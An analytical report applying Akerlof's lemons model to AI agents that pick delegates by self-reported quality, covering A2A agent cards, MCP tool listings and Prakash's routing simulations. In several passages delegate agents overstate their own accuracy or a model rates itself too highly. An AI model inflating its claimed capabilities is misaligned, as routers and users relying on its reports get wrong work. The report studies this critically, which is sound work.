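# Adverse selection among AI agents chosen by self-reported quality

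## How an AI agent gets chosen on its own word

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a market knows the quality of the goods and the other does not, and what is on offer gets worse as a result. The economist George Akerlof set out the idea in 1970 using the example of used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is a dud and the buyer can only guess. The problem can now arise among AI agents, which increasingly hand work to other agents and often choose them by reading descriptions written by those agents' own vendors.

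In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out by calling other software. It may call a simple tool, such as a weather service, or pass a whole task to another agent. The second agent may belong to a different company and run on a different model, and the first agent usually cannot inspect its inner workings.

### One task, handed over

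Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a planning agent that has to review a contract. The planner splits the job into pieces, one of which is to summarise the indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. It searches a registry (a directory of agents), finds an agent whose listing names exactly this skill, and sends it the task. A few seconds later the agent returns a tidy summary, and the planner puts it into the final document.

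The summary is wrong. The agent that wrote it runs on a small, cheap model that produces fluent legal prose but mixes up which party indemnifies which. The planner had no sign of the error, because the summary arrived on time, in the right format and without an error message.

Errors compound when agents delegate in a chain. Mittal calculates that if three agents work one after another and each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). This assumes that the errors are independent and that no agent catches an earlier agent's mistake.

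The delegate is the agent or tool that receives a task. The router is the program, person or other agent that picks the delegate; in the contract case, the planner is the router. A delegate's true quality is how likely it is to do a given kind of task correctly, or how correctly it does it. Its claimed quality is what the delegate or its vendor states, with no outside check. Inflation is claimed quality minus true quality. If a delegate gets 70% of indemnification summaries right and its vendor advertises 95%, the inflation is 25 percentage points.

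A vendor can overstate a delegate's quality without lying. It may have tested the delegate only on easy contracts, or asked the model to rate itself and believed the answer. Because quality depends on the type of task, a figure that is accurate for short leases can be far too high for long merger agreements.

### What a listing contains

Two open standards cover most of this process. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) governs how one agent delegates work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how an agent uses a tool. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released A2A in April 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it.

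An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file that normally sits at a fixed address on the agent's own web domain. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which the agent takes requests, the formats it accepts and returns, its "capabilities" and its skills. "Capabilities" are technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its results. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a prose description and some tags, and the vendor may add sample requests. The card has no field for an error rate, a test result or the date of the last evaluation.

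The closest the A2A specification comes to a measure of quality is its definition of skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", with no likelihood attached. *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's field-by-field reference to the same version, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest". The specification's sample card describes an imaginary route planner that provides "advanced route planning" and calculates "the optimal driving route". "Advanced" and "optimal" are quality claims that take no effort to write. Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads the skills list when it decides whether to send work, so the sample requests on a card are "closer to product copy" than to documentation.

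A vendor could publish evidence in the card's extensions field, which holds a link, a description and any parameters the vendor chooses. But the specification's examples of extensions concern citations and geolocation, and a router can normally ignore an extension it does not recognize. Any accuracy figure in the field would still be self-reported.

MCP listings contain less information. Under the current rules, published in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and dated 28 July, a tool definition has a name, a description, a specification of the inputs, and optionally a display title, icons, a specification of the outputs and some annotations. The design lets the language model find and call tools by itself, though the rules recommend that a person be able to refuse a call. The output specification only allows a check on the form of a result, so if a weather tool must return a temperature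 as a number, a wrong number still passes.

The annotations do not fill the gap either, because they all concern risk. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that they mark whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. Under the rules, client software should distrust annotations from any server it does not already trust. The Model Context Protocol working group on annotations is discussing four draft proposals, none of which mentions measured accuracy in its title. They cover preflight checks, trust and sensitivity labels, a fuller set of annotations, and model preferences.

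Mittal found that both standards lack information a careful router would want: how reliable the delegate is, under what conditions its reliability falls, what evidence supports the claim, when the claim expires, and any signal of trust. A reliable agent and one that confidently overstates its abilities can therefore publish identical listings.

### What a signature proves

A2A lets a vendor sign its agent card, but the signature is not evidence of the agent's quality. The vendor puts the card's text into a standard form and uses a private key to compute a signature from it. The router fetches the matching public key, puts the card it received into the same form, and checks that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has changed the text along the way.

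A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an impostor from editing a good vendor's card and passing it off as the original, but it doesn't stop a vendor from exaggerating in its own card. If the vendor of the careless contract summariser signs its card, the check succeeds and the summaries are no more accurate than before. Ghumare similarly tells builders that after verifying a signature, they must still decide whether they want to give work to the organisation behind the key.

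### Four ways to choose

If a router picks at random among several candidates, nothing a candidate has written changes its odds once it is in the pool. But a false claim can still get it into the pool. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* guide describes registries that routers search by skill, tag or provider name, so a search by skill can return a candidate that lists the skill but does not have it.

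Self-reports can influence the choice more when agents are chosen by listed skill. A2A has no agreed vocabulary of skills, and Ghumare writes that in practice a language model or a routing table maintained by the builder does the matching. When a model does it, a vendor can gain both by claiming a skill and by describing it attractively.

A router can also choose the delegate with the highest claimed score, but this rule is the most vulnerable to inflated claims. A delegate with a true quality of 0.60 that claims 0.95 beats one with a true quality of 0.80 that claims 0.80. Choosing this way can produce worse results than choosing at random, a finding that Prakash (2026) named the "provenance paradox" in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*.

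The router can also go by a measured record. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market that works this way. Each agent has a hidden skill level and a public reputation for each type of task. After every job, the platform scores the work and updates the agent's reputation, giving more weight to recent results. It ranks bids by reputation and price, and newcomers start with the community's average reputation. The ranking doesn't use an agent's opinion of itself, although that opinion can still influence which jobs the agent bids for and at what price. A measured record requires someone to score the work, which nobody did in the contract case. A record of completed tasks alone would have counted the bad summary as a success. Attested quality is a figure that someone other than the delegate has measured or checked, and it costs money to produce.

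Honest scores do not guarantee a better choice, at least on a small scale. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) compared three routing rules on 30 tasks with a pool of three small models, using another model to grade the answers from 1 to 10. Matching by skill name averaged 7.43, random choice 6.95, and routing by a detailed identity card, which included a quality hint between 0 and 1, averaged 6.80. Prakash fixed the hints in advance, so the delegates could not inflate them. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the identity-card condition also changed the instructions that the delegates received. The experiment is too small to rank the rules, but it shows why random choice is a serious baseline when the pool is small. With three delegates, it finds the best one a third of the time.

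The form of a claim also matters. Some experiments use numbers and others use prose, and a result from one kind may not hold in the other. Any program can sort numbers, taking each as given, so a lead of 0.01 is enough to win. Prose needs a reader, usually a language model, which might discount an exaggerated claim or accept it, and there is no fixed amount by which "advanced" exceeds "good". Inflated prose tends to add a flattering adjective or claim a function that does not exist. Neither A2A nor MCP has a field for a score, so routers could follow the rule tested in score experiments only by adding something to today's standards. Experiments on wording are closer to current practice. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) altered the descriptions of MCP tools and measured how behaviour changed.

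### How large the marketplaces are, and how accurate

Open directories of tools are growing fast. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 16,548 servers (programs that each offer one or more tools) in the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Agents are harder to count than tools because A2A has no standard registry. Builders who want an index of agents must make or buy one.

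Many of the listed tools do not run. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the active ones that install locally from npm, a large public library of software packages, and tried each once without making repairs or supplying passwords. Only 48.8% started properly, while 37.5% failed to start and 13.3% needed credentials. In a hand-picked set of 24 servers, 66.7% started. Some of the failures might have started on a second attempt, and locally run npm packages make up less than a third of the registry, so the figure does not describe the whole registry. Among the servers that did run, Afsar found no fatal errors in the input specifications of 2,766 tools. These results do not show whether the tools return correct answers.

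Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, come closer to measuring inflation. They compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. A language model judged each pair twice, once when prompted to confirm a match and once when prompted to find a mismatch, and a further step settled disagreements. About 1,900 pairs (9.93%) did not match. Most of the mismatches misstated what the tool does, and overclaiming was a prominent problem. A typical overclaim would be to describe a tool as searching local and cloud files when its code searches only local ones. A small share of servers accounted for most of the problem tools.

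That 9.93% is not an inflation rate as defined above, because it also counts undisclosed side effects and descriptions that leave out functions. It also misses every tool whose code attempts what the description promises but does it badly. The contract summariser would pass, because its code does send clauses to a model and return a summary.

Listings also have faults that make a tool hard to use correctly but do not make it look better than it is. *From Docs to Descriptions* covers 10,831 MCP servers, of which 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 did not describe what their tools return.

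Marketplaces also offer "agent skills", which are bundles of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows. They are unrelated to the skills listed on an A2A card. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, cite a count of 238,180 unique skills by March 2026. They examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with readable headers, 770 declared any permissions, and 59% of those understated what the bundle could do. A skill that understates its access to files may still do its job very well, so this finding doesn't measure quality. But it does show that skill authors often leave an optional field blank or fill it in wrongly when nobody checks, which is a reason to doubt any proposal to add an optional field for accuracy.

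Mittal's title borrows "lemon", Akerlof's word for a bad used car. Like a used-car seller, the vendor usually knows more than the router about how good the delegate is, and writing a better description takes no effort. Akerlof concluded that owners of good cars stop offering them for sale. Do hidden quality and effortless claims make good delegates lose out too?

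## Akerlof's model of adverse selection

In the model Akerlof (1970) presents in *The Market for "Lemons"*, good cars leave the market even though no seller lies. Someone who buys a new car knows only what share of new cars are lemons. After driving it for a while, the owner has a much better idea of whether it is a lemon, but a potential buyer doesn't. Because buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price.

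That price has to be lower than the price of a new car. Otherwise the owner of a lemon could sell it, buy a new car with the money and get a fresh chance at a good one. The owner of a good used car therefore can't sell it for what it is worth, or even for the price of an untested new car. Many such owners keep their cars, so most of the used cars on sale are lemons.

Akerlof compares this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but notes that the comparison is incomplete. Both people in a payment can presumably tell a good coin from a bad one, whereas only the seller of a used car can tell whether the car is good.

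### A market where no price works

Akerlof then gives an example with two groups of people, one that owns all the cars and one that owns none. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the average is 1. An owner values a car at an amount of money equal to its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that amount.

An owner's reservation value is what the owner gains by not selling, so it is the lowest price the owner will accept. In this example it equals the car's quality. Since a buyer always values a car more than its owner does, every car has a price that would leave both better off. If everyone could see quality, a car of quality 1.6 would sell for between 1.6 and 2.4.

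Now suppose only the owners can see quality, so all cars must sell at one price. A natural price to try is 1.5, what a car of average quality is worth to a buyer.

1. Owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them, because the price is less than the cars are worth to them.
2. The cars still on offer run from 0 to 1.5, and their average quality is 0.75.
3. A car of quality 0.75 is worth 1.125 to a buyer.
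4. Buyers who work this out refuse to pay 1.5.

Lowering the price to 1.125 doesn't help, because more owners then withdraw. In the table below, each price after the first is what buyers would have been willing to pay for the cars in the row above.

| Price | Share of cars on offer | Average quality on offer | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.13 |
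| 1.13 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The same thing happens at every price. At a price *p* of up to 2, the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to *p*, so their average quality is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no cars sell at any price, although every sale could have benefited both sides.

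Akerlof's proof doesn't require the market to decay round by round, as it does in the table. Buyers who understand the owners' position would refuse to buy from the start.

The market collapses because the owners know more than the buyers. Akerlof also works out what happens if the owners know no more than the buyers do. Every owner then values a car at the average, 1, and every buyer values it at 1.5, so all the cars can sell at a price between 1 and 1.5. If there are *N* cars and the buyers have enough money for all of them, the total gain is *N*/2. That gain disappears if only the owners learn which cars are good.

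Buyers can also know something that sellers don't. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for people over 65, who know more about their own health than an insurer does. When the premium rises, the healthiest people drop out, the remaining customers are sicker on average, and even the higher premium is too low. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. Akerlof says only that such statistics "do not contradict" the argument. This caution is fair because older people might go without insurance for other reasons, such as low income.

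### Five premises

The collapse depends on five premises.

1. The seller knows the quality and the buyer does not. If neither side knew, all the cars could sell, as in the case above.
2. The buyer expects the average quality on offer and pays accordingly. This is the average of the cars actually for sale, which is lower than the average of all cars. A buyer who confused the two would pay 1.5 for a car worth 1.125 on average. Three quarters of the cars would then sell, and the buyers would lose money.
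3. The reservation value rises with quality. If every owner would accept 0.5 for any car, good or bad, then all the cars would be on offer at any price above 0.5, and buyers would pay up to 1.5.
4. Quality is fixed before the sale. Owners decide whether to sell, but they can't make a car better or worse.
5. Quality cannot be proved cheaply. If a trusted mechanic could certify a car for next to nothing, the owner of a car of quality 2 would get the certificate and sell the car for up to 3.

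Akerlof doesn't set out these premises as a list. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove, 1993) gives four conditions that a market must meet to show adverse selection in Akerlof's sense. Two are close to premises above, namely that one side can judge quality better than the other and that warranties and reputations do not fully remove the uncertainty. The other two are that both sides care about quality and that the better-informed side does not set the price, since an owner who holds out for a high price may reveal that the car is good.

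The third premise is the one that least clearly applies to AI delegates. An owner who sells a car no longer has it, so keeping a good car is worth something. A vendor can offer the same delegate to a thousand routers at once, so it is less clear what it would gain by withholding a good one.

### Nobody is fooled

In the worked example, the owners say nothing about their cars, and the buyers correctly estimate the average quality at each price. Good cars still leave the market because the price is low. An owner could announce that a car is excellent, but the owner of a lemon could say the same thing for free, so the claim would not raise the price. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

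This makes the model very different from the case of the contract summariser, where the planner took a listing at face value. One of Akerlof's buyers would have assumed that any listing might belong to a careless vendor, and would have offered every vendor less money. The provenance paradox also needs a router that takes scores at face value. Good delegates can lose work both in the paradox and in Akerlof's model, but in his model they lose it because buyers are sceptical. An experiment in which inflated scores mislead a router is therefore not evidence of Akerlof's mechanism.

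Akerlof treats dishonesty as an application of the model. He describes sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones, and argues that the harm includes the loss of honest business as well as what cheated customers lose. In his worked example, dishonesty costs half a unit per car, which is the whole gain from trade, and the market shrinks from *N* cars to none. Even here the loss comes from buyers' caution, since no cars are sold and so nobody pays a good car's price for a lemon.

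### Moral hazard and fraud

Customers can also get poor quality because of moral hazard, in which someone whose conduct they can't observe chooses low effort or low quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, describes moral hazard as a problem that arises after the two sides have signed a contract. Adverse selection arises before they sign. In medical insurance, adverse selection occurs if sick people are keener to buy a policy, and moral hazard occurs if people take less care of themselves once they have one. Fraud requires a false statement made to deceive somebody, such as a lie about an illness on the application form.

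All three could lie behind a bad contract summary:

- Some vendors have always used a small, cheap model. If routers can't identify them, and therefore pay so little that vendors with better models withdraw, that is adverse selection.
- A vendor might use a large model while routers are testing the delegate and switch to a cheap one when the paid work arrives. That is moral hazard.
- A vendor might advertise 95% accuracy while knowing that the true figure is 70%, and win the task because the router believes it. That is fraud.

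The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Testing a delegate before hiring it works well if the delegate has always been bad, but does little if the vendor changes the model afterwards. A vendor that sincerely believes its inflated figure fits none of these descriptions, and it violates Akerlof's first premise because the seller doesn't know the quality either.

In his introduction, Akerlof writes that sellers have an incentive to market poor-quality goods because the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provided it. A seller who responds by producing worse goods is making a hidden choice about quality. The worked example rules out such choices by fixing the quality of every car in advance.

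### Partial and complete unravelling

When good sellers leave, average quality falls, so buyers pay less, which drives out more sellers. Economists call this unravelling. The market unravels completely in Akerlof's example, but fairly small changes to the numbers would stop the unravelling partway or prevent it.

One such change is to make buyers value the cars more. If a buyer valued a car at *k* times its quality, the cars on offer at a price *p* would be worth *k* × *p*/2 to buyers on average, so trade would need a *k* of at least 2. Akerlof's buyers have a *k* of only 1.5. Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*, find that this threshold also holds when quality is not evenly spread. To prevent a collapse, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality if the worst goods are worth nothing, but only slightly more than the average if there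 is a minimum quality above zero.

A minimum quality can restore trade. Suppose somebody removes the worst quarter of Akerlof's cars, so that quality runs from 0.5 to 2, and buyers still value a car at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1.5, owners offer the cars with quality from 0.5 to 1.5. The average quality of these cars is 1, so buyers value them at exactly 1.5 and the market can settle at that price. Two thirds of the remaining cars sell, where none did before, and owners keep the best third.

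Whether good cars sell also depends on the share of lemons. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses a version of the model with only two qualities, in which owners of good cars leave the market if their cars are worth more to them than the average car is worth to a buyer. Suppose a bad car is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer, while a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer. If half the cars are bad, the average car is worth $7,000 to a buyer. Owners of good cars refuse that price, and only the bad cars sell, for between $3,000 and $4,000. If a fifth are bad, the average car is worth $8,800, and the good cars can sell as well. With these numbers, owners of good cars leave once more than a third of the cars are bad.

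Trade also survives when people have reasons to sell other than getting rid of a lemon. A car dealer may have accepted too many similar cars in part exchange and want to sell some regardless of quality. Genesove shows that such sales keep the average quality high enough for a market to exist. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (1999) models sellers who prefer new cars and must do something with their old ones. In that model the used-car market never shuts down, and the volume of trade can be large even when buyers know far less than sellers.

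### What happens in real used-car markets

Used-car markets exist, so complete unravelling is not the normal outcome. Researchers have instead looked for signs that cars on sale are worse than the cars people keep, or that buyers pay less because they suspect this.

Bond (1982), in *A Direct Test of the "Lemons" Model*, studied pickup trucks. If owners mostly sell the bad ones, trucks bought used should need more repairs than trucks of the same age and mileage bought new. According to the summary of this study and a 1984 follow-up in *The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002), Bond found no such difference among trucks less than ten years old, but older trucks that had recently changed hands did need more frequent repairs. *Lemons in the used car market*, a later dissertation, also found that cars acquired used cost no more to maintain than cars of similar age acquired new.

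Repair records are an imperfect test for adverse selection. Emons and Sheldon point out that buyers may knowingly choose worse vehicles, perhaps because they mind the risk or the repairs less than the sellers do, in which case sellers aren't hiding the vehicles' quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that adverse selection is also hard to distinguish from moral hazard in practice. An owner who plans to sell a truck next year might stop changing the oil, and its repair records would then look much like those of a truck that had always been a lemon.

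Genesove instead used prices from an American wholesale auction where dealers sell used cars to each other. Each car spends about a minute and a half at the auction block. Bidders can look at the running engine and check the mileage, but they can't test the brakes. The seller has had plenty of time to examine the car. This is close to the situation in Akerlof's model.

The test compares new-car dealers, who also sell used cars, with dealers who sell only used cars. A dealer who regularly has too many cars of one kind will send some good ones to auction along with the bad, while a dealer with no surplus will send mainly bad ones. For cars that look the same, bidders should therefore pay more to the type of dealer that sends a larger share of its cars to auction. In a postal survey, new-car dealers sold 55% of their trade-ins from the 1984 model year wholesale, compared with 28% for used-car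 dealers. There was no clear difference for 1987 and 1988 cars.

Genesove then recorded the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989. New-car dealers received 17% more for 1984 cars, or about $400, and no significant premium for 1987 and 1988 cars, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a premium for 1985 cars, since new-car dealers sold 43% of those wholesale and used-car dealers sold 27%, but Genesove found no significant one. A joint test of the 1984 and 1985 premiums gave a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Genesove calls this "weak evidence" of adverse selection.

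Emons and Sheldon found a stronger effect in private sales. They used 5,333 official safety inspections of 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basel-City, and compared cars inspected because of a sale with cars inspected routinely. Their estimates imply that about 44% of privately sold cars had a defect, against 24% of cars with the same mileage and engine type at routine inspections. They describe this as a 27% higher chance of a defect, which seems to understate the difference. The 27% matches the relative drop in the chance of a clean result, from 76% to 56%. Only 165 of the inspections were for private sales, and Emons and Sheldon conclude that the problem is not widespread.

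About 16% of cars sold by dealers had defects, a lower share than in the routine group. Emons and Sheldon suggest that dealers repair faults before the inspection, and they connect the result to Akerlof's expectation that guarantees and brand names would develop to counteract the effects of hidden quality. Most used-car markets have such protections, which may be one reason the measured effects of adverse selection are often small. The effects could be larger in a market without them, such as one where routers choose agents by their agent cards.

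The newest study, *Durables and Lemons* (summarised by Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026, in *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?*), uses Danish records that link car ownership to income and wealth. It estimates a "lemons penalty", the gap between the price a car sells for and the average value of such cars in the whole population. The penalty is 12% of the price for an owner who sells within the first year, and it falls sharply after that. One plausible reason is that buyers are suspicious of a car whose owner is selling it so soon. The Swiss data support this, since owners there were most likely to resell a used car fairly early, as they would be if they were discovering its faults. According to the Danish estimates, the penalty also greatly reduces the number of cars sold, but the market stays open.

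## Why picking the highest claim can do worse than chance

A credulous router treats every claim as accurate and gives the task to the delegate that claims the most, whereas Akerlof's buyers ignore what a seller says about a car. In the simulation behind the provenance paradox, Prakash found that such a router got worse work than one that picked delegates at random.

Routers of this kind are easy to build. LDP, the protocol that Prakash's papers develop, comes with a software kit in which each delegate publishes an identity card with a quality score. The developer types in the score when writing the delegate, and the kit's sample card doesn't show where it came from. A builder can then set the router to choose by quality.

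### Ten simulated delegates

Prakash's pool has ten delegates, with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven are honest, meaning their claimed quality is within 0.02 of the truth. The other three overstate their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which puts their claims above everyone else's. For each task, the simulation records the output's quality as the chosen delegate's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules.

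| Router picks | Mean output quality | Tasks given to the best delegate | Tasks given to an inflator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 6% | 25% |
| The highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 0% | 100% |
| The highest attested quality | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |

The claims never change and the router doesn't use the results, so one delegate probably did all 100 tasks in the middle row. The spread in its output (0.04) is about what the added noise alone would produce. The abstract describes this as selecting "the worst delegates", but the range of true quality starts at 0.45, so the pool may have included worse ones.

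The result in the bottom row is built into the simulation, where "attested" means that the router ranks delegates by their true quality, with no measurement error, outdated tests or cost. The 0.95 is therefore a ceiling for any real system of measured scores, and the simulation can't show how close one would get.

The headline effect size is also misleading. Prakash reports a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread) of 9.51. The results table lists it for attested against random routing, and the conclusion cites it as evidence that claims do worse than random. But the published averages and spreads give a *d* of about 2.2 for attested against random and about 10 for attested against claimed, so the 9.51 seems to belong to the second comparison. For claimed against random, which is the paradox itself, the table gives a *d* of 0.98 in random's favour,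 which is still a large effect.

A bigger limitation is that Prakash built the inflated claims into the pool. The simulation shows what happens if a few mediocre delegates exaggerate wildly while all the good ones tell the truth, but it is not evidence that real delegates behave this way.

### Ten cases out of 36

To test how much the result depends on the set-up, Prakash also varied the share of inflators (10%, 30%, 50% or 70%), the amount of inflation (0.10–0.15, 0.25–0.35 or 0.40–0.50) and the number of delegates (5, 10 or 20). Routing by claims did worse than random in 10 of the 36 configurations (28%).

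Most of the configurations where routing by claims did worse than chance had at least 30% inflators and medium or high inflation. Eighteen configurations had those settings, and routing by claims did worse than chance in at most ten of them. In the 26 configurations where it did at least as well as chance, it never matched attested routing.

According to the abstract, the paradox "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present". That is too strong, because every configuration was meant to include dishonest delegates and most showed no paradox. The description in the body of the paper, "real but not universal", is better. The 28% figure is not an estimate of how often the paradox would occur in practice, since a different choice of configurations would have given a different percentage.

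### The check with Claude models

Prakash then repeated the comparison with three delegates built on Anthropic's Claude models. Prakash again assigned the quality claims instead of having the models make them: 0.85 for Claude Sonnet, 0.80 for the smaller Claude Haiku, and 0.95 for a version of Haiku deliberately weakened by an instruction to answer in one or two sentences. Prakash tested each selection rule on ten reasoning tasks, and Claude Sonnet graded the answers from 1 to 10.

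The router that followed claims always chose the weakened Haiku and averaged 8.90, while random choice averaged 9.30. This is weak evidence for the paradox, though Prakash takes it as confirmation. An average gap of 0.4 over ten tasks is four grading points in total, and Prakash reports neither a measure of spread nor a significance test. The judge was also one of the delegates, so it sometimes graded its own answers.

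Attested routing always chose Sonnet and averaged 9.30, the same as random selection, so knowing the true ranking didn't improve the score. If the random picks were spread evenly over the three delegates, ordinary Haiku would have needed an average of about 9.7, higher than Sonnet's, to bring the random score up to 9.30. Either Sonnet wasn't the best delegate on these tasks, or ten tasks were too few to show that it was.

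### An earlier meaning of the term

Prakash's earlier *LDP* paper used the phrase "provenance paradox" in a different sense, for an experiment in which a model combined delegates' answers instead of choosing one delegate. Three delegates answered the same question in each of 15 tasks. In some runs, the model also received provenance data, which recorded which delegate had produced each answer, how confident the delegate was and whether anyone had verified the answer.

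A judge model gave the combined answers an average score of 7.85 out of 10 without provenance data, 7.65 with accurate data and 6.85 with misleading data. Prakash called it a paradox that provenance is valuable only if someone verifies it, but verification adds complexity and cost.

The results are suggestive at best. The gap between accurate data and none was well within chance. Prakash calls the harm from misleading data significant but doesn't report a test of it. Based on the published spreads, the drop from 7.85 to 6.85 is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two sets of scores are independent. The misleading data also gave one delegate's answer a false confidence score of 0.99 and falsely marked it as verified, so even a reader who trusted only verified scores would have been misled.

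### When the highest claim loses to chance

Simple algebra shows why some pools produce the paradox and others don't, which neither experiment explains. A delegate with true quality *q* and inflation *b* claims a quality of *q* + *b*. A credulous router picks the delegate with the highest claim, while a random router gets the pool's average *q* in the long run. The credulous router therefore does worse than random exactly when the delegate with the highest claim has below-average *q*.

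A poor delegate beats a good one only if the extra amount by which it inflates its claim exceeds its shortfall in quality. For example, a delegate with a true quality of 0.55 must inflate its claim by more than 0.40 to beat an honest one at 0.95.

The paradox requires a minimum amount of inflation. If the best delegate is honest, a below-average delegate can win only by inflating its claim by more than the gap between the pool's average quality and the best delegate's quality. In Prakash's pool that gap is 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27. Inflation of 0.10 to 0.15 could never produce the paradox in such a pool, inflation of 0.25 to 0.35 might, and inflation of 0.40 to 0.50 is well above the minimum. If the pools in the 36 configurations had a similar range of quality, this would explain why the bad cases needed at least medium inflation.

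Picking the highest claim does worse than chance only if the biggest overstatements come disproportionately from the worse delegates. Large inflation alone isn't enough. If each delegate's inflation were random and independent of its quality, higher true quality could only help a delegate reach the top of the list, so the winner would be at least as good, on average, as a random pick. Prakash's pool meets the condition because its honest delegates are better on average than its inflators.

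The size of the loss is also easy to work out. Let *d* now stand for the share of inflators in the pool, *H* for the average true quality of the honest delegates and *L* for that of the inflators. Suppose an inflator of typical quality always wins. The credulous router then gets *L*, while the random router gets (1 − *d*)*H* + *dL*. The difference between them is:

loss = (1 − *d*) × (*H* − *L*)

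Prakash's figures fit this. A quarter of the random router's tasks went to inflators, and its average was 0.68. If the inflators averaged 0.55, the honest delegates averaged about 0.72. With 30% inflators in the pool, the formula gives a loss of 0.7 × 0.17, or 0.12, against a reported difference of 0.13. The small discrepancy comes from rounding and from the random router happening to pick inflators 25 times instead of the expected 30.

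Under the formula, adding inflators to the pool makes it more likely that one of them will win, but reduces the loss relative to random routing when one does, because the random router also picks inflators more often. If every agent in the pool is an inflator, the loss is zero.

The table below shows both effects in a hypothetical pool of ten delegates. The honest delegates have an average quality of 0.75, and the best of them has a quality of 0.95. The inflators all have a quality of 0.55, and each has a 30% chance of claiming a higher quality than the best honest delegate. If none of them does, the router picks the best honest delegate.

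| Inflators | Random router | Loss if an inflator wins | Chance that one wins | Credulous router, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 30% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 66% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 83% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 92% | 0.58 |

With one inflator, trusting the claims works well because the router usually gets the best delegate. With three, it does no better than chance, and with five or seven it does slightly worse, by about 0.03 in both cases. Absolute quality keeps falling as inflators are added, but the random router's results fall too, so the gap stays small in this pool. These numbers depend on the 30% chance of winning. If that chance were higher, it would take fewer inflators to make trusting the claims worse than choosing at random.

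### When everyone inflates

If all delegates inflate their claims by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the router still picks the best delegate, though its quality is lower than claimed. A pool in which every delegate adds 0.05 is less honest than Prakash's, where seven out of ten tell the truth, but the router does much better with it.

That argument assumes that scores can rise without limit. On a scale that stops at 1, equal inflation can produce ties. Suppose ten delegates have true qualities spaced evenly from 0.45 to 0.95, and each inflates its score by 0.40, up to the maximum. The best seven all claim 1.00. A router that breaks the tie at random gets an average quality of 0.78, which is better than the 0.70 it would get by choosing at random from all ten but well below the best delegate's 0.95. If the inflation is so large that all ten claim 1.00, the scores carry no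 information and the router does no better than choosing at random.

A ceiling of 1.00 on claims also gives poor delegates more room to exaggerate. A delegate at 0.95 can overstate its quality by at most 0.05, while one at 0.55 can overstate it by 0.45. If the poor delegate claims 1.00, it only ties with the good one if that one also claims 1.00, but it wins if the good one honestly reports 0.95.

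Breaking ties at random takes some care, because language models don't do it by default. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of identical tool listings, and both models picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Vendors who can influence the order of a list can exploit ties in claimed quality.

### No price and no exit

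Unlike Akerlof's market, Prakash's simulation has no price, so low expected quality can't push the payment below a good delegate's reservation value. No delegates leave, and the pool has the same ten members and the same average quality after the hundredth task as it had at the start. This isn't adverse selection, because all of the harm comes from sending tasks to the wrong member of an unchanged pool.

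The credulous router could also raise its average from 0.55 to 0.68 by ignoring the scores and choosing at random. Akerlof's buyers can't improve their results this way because they already ignore what sellers say.

### Disappointment without dishonesty

A router that picks the agent with the highest score will usually get one that is worse than its score, even when nobody has a motive to inflate scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than the estimate. This is true even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated.

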